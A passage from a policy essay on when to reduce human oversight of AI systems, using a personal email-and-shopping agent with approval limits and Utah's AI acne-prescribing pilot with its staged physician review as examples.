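A claimant who loses her payment by mistake should get it back the same day, along with any late fees the mistake caused. Someone other than the approving official should hear her appeal. The agency should reconsider the arrangement after six months, or sooner if the law changes or appeals reverse more than, say, 5% of the suspensions.

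### A personal agent

An AI agent that handles a woman's email and shopping can harm her and the people she deals with. The table uses limits she might set for herself.

| Action | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail and drafting replies | It sees private messages it does not need | Limits on which folders it can open |
| Confirming a meeting with a known contact | Somebody misses a meeting | A ten-minute delay in which she can cancel the message |
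| Writing to a stranger, attaching a file or agreeing to terms | It reveals a secret or commits her to something | Approval |
| Buying from a familiar shop, up to $30 an item and $100 a month | She loses up to $100 a month | Limits, and a notice of each purchase |
| Spending more, paying someone new or starting a subscription | She suffers a large or repeated loss | Approval |

Some emails need stricter control than small purchases. A spending cap limits the damage from a bad purchase, and shops often give refunds, but an email can reveal a friend's diagnosis, which can't be undone. The agent should therefore also ask before it shares private information about anyone else, even with a known contact.

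She would judge many messages better than the agent because she knows the people involved. But approving 40 messages a day would soon lead to approval fatigue, so only the few that could do real harm should need her approval. At night, the agent should wait until morning to send messages that normally go out after a ten-minute delay.

She is free to raise her own spending limit, since it is her money. She cannot consent on her friend's behalf, so convenience is a weaker reason to stop approving messages about the friend. People who receive the agent's messages also need a way to reach her directly and correct mistakes. She should review the settings after a month, and again whenever the agent gets a new tool or model, or sends something she has to apologize for.

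### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a gradual reduction of human control in medicine. After an adult completes a questionnaire and a face scan, Nolla Health's app can choose an acne treatment and issue a first prescription. The one-year pilot ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | Patients and minimum length | What physicians do |
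|---|---|---|
| Approval | First 100, four weeks | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Full review afterwards | Up to 500, eight weeks | A physician reviews every case, at least weekly |
| Sampling | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every escalation or side effect |

The table follows ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, and largely matches the state's account. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes one approving physician, daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly sample at the end.

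Limits set in advance provide much of the control at every stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the AI may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments. "Hard stops" block or escalate cases where the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Acne cream is a sensible place to start by the office's standard, since the office is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

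Double approval is also expensive for a service that costs $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour and needs three minutes per prescription, two approvals cost $15, or about three months of the subscription. Requiring both permanently could price out patients who have no other way to get treatment. This is a good reason to reduce human control, provided the evidence supports it.

#### What should permit each step down

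According to ABC News, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval before it can move to the next stage. The state also requires the AI to catch all of the hard stops.

The agreement target is low. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, has to exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Renewing a prescription is easier than writing the first one, so Nolla may find such targets harder to reach. A hundred patients are also too few to measure agreement precisely. If physicians agreed in 95 of 100 cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%.

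The rate at which clinicians agree with an AI also does not show how safe it is, because harmless and dangerous disagreements count equally. Two good dermatologists might choose different creams for the same patient, and that would count the same as a prescription that endangered a pregnancy. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that in the Doctronic pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements carried only mild risk. The number of prescriptions physicians would have blocked as unsafe is a more useful measure. Some physicians should also choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, so that it cannot influence them.

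The requirement of no serious adverse events does not show that the AI is safe alone, because while physicians approve every prescription, they can block the dangerous ones. The number of patients is also small. An AI that seriously harmed 3% of its patients would still have about a 5% chance of harming none of the first 100. The chance would be about the same for an AI with a 0.6% rate of serious harm after 500 patients. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, so four weeks may be too short even to learn whether the treatment helped.

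A better standard for ending approval would require at least 300 cases in which physicians judged none of the AI's choices unsafe. That would make an unsafe rate above 1% unlikely. Testers should also submit invented patients who should trigger each hard stop, because 100 real patients may include no one who is pregnant. The results should be broken down by group, since acne can look different on darker skin. Doctronic's agreement already does something similar with medicines. It used to let the company advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 in each medication group.

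Moving from full review to sampling requires different evidence. Reviewers should have shown that they find mistakes early enough to contact the patient and change the treatment. The sample also has to be large enough to reveal a decline in the AI's performance. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are unsafe. A random 10% sample has about a one-in-three chance of including none of the unsafe ones. Physicians would find more of them if they also checked every case close to a hard stop, such as acne just below the severity limit.

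#### Who checks, and what happens after a mistake

A company that saves money each time human control is reduced should not be the only one to evaluate the results. Doctronic's published figures came from its own physicians, though Utah has started an independent review. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot but limited evidence from before its launch, and called for independent evaluation.

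In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend that pilot. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supported them. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason is reasonable while a physician reviews each one, but it will no longer apply once the AI issues prescriptions directly.

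Utah has planned well for restoring human control. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Patients can consult a physician for free at any time and keep their right to sue for malpractice. The company must carry insurance for harm the AI causes or be able to pay for that harm itself.

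The physician's position is less satisfactory. Every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name, but once sampling begins, physicians will not read most of them. It is fair to hold that physician responsible for the treatment rules and the decision to rely on the AI, but not for a mistake in a file nobody asked them to open.

Success with acne cream would not justify the same steps for a more dangerous drug. The pilot excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. Because that harm is permanent, 500 patients would be far too few to justify ending physician approval.
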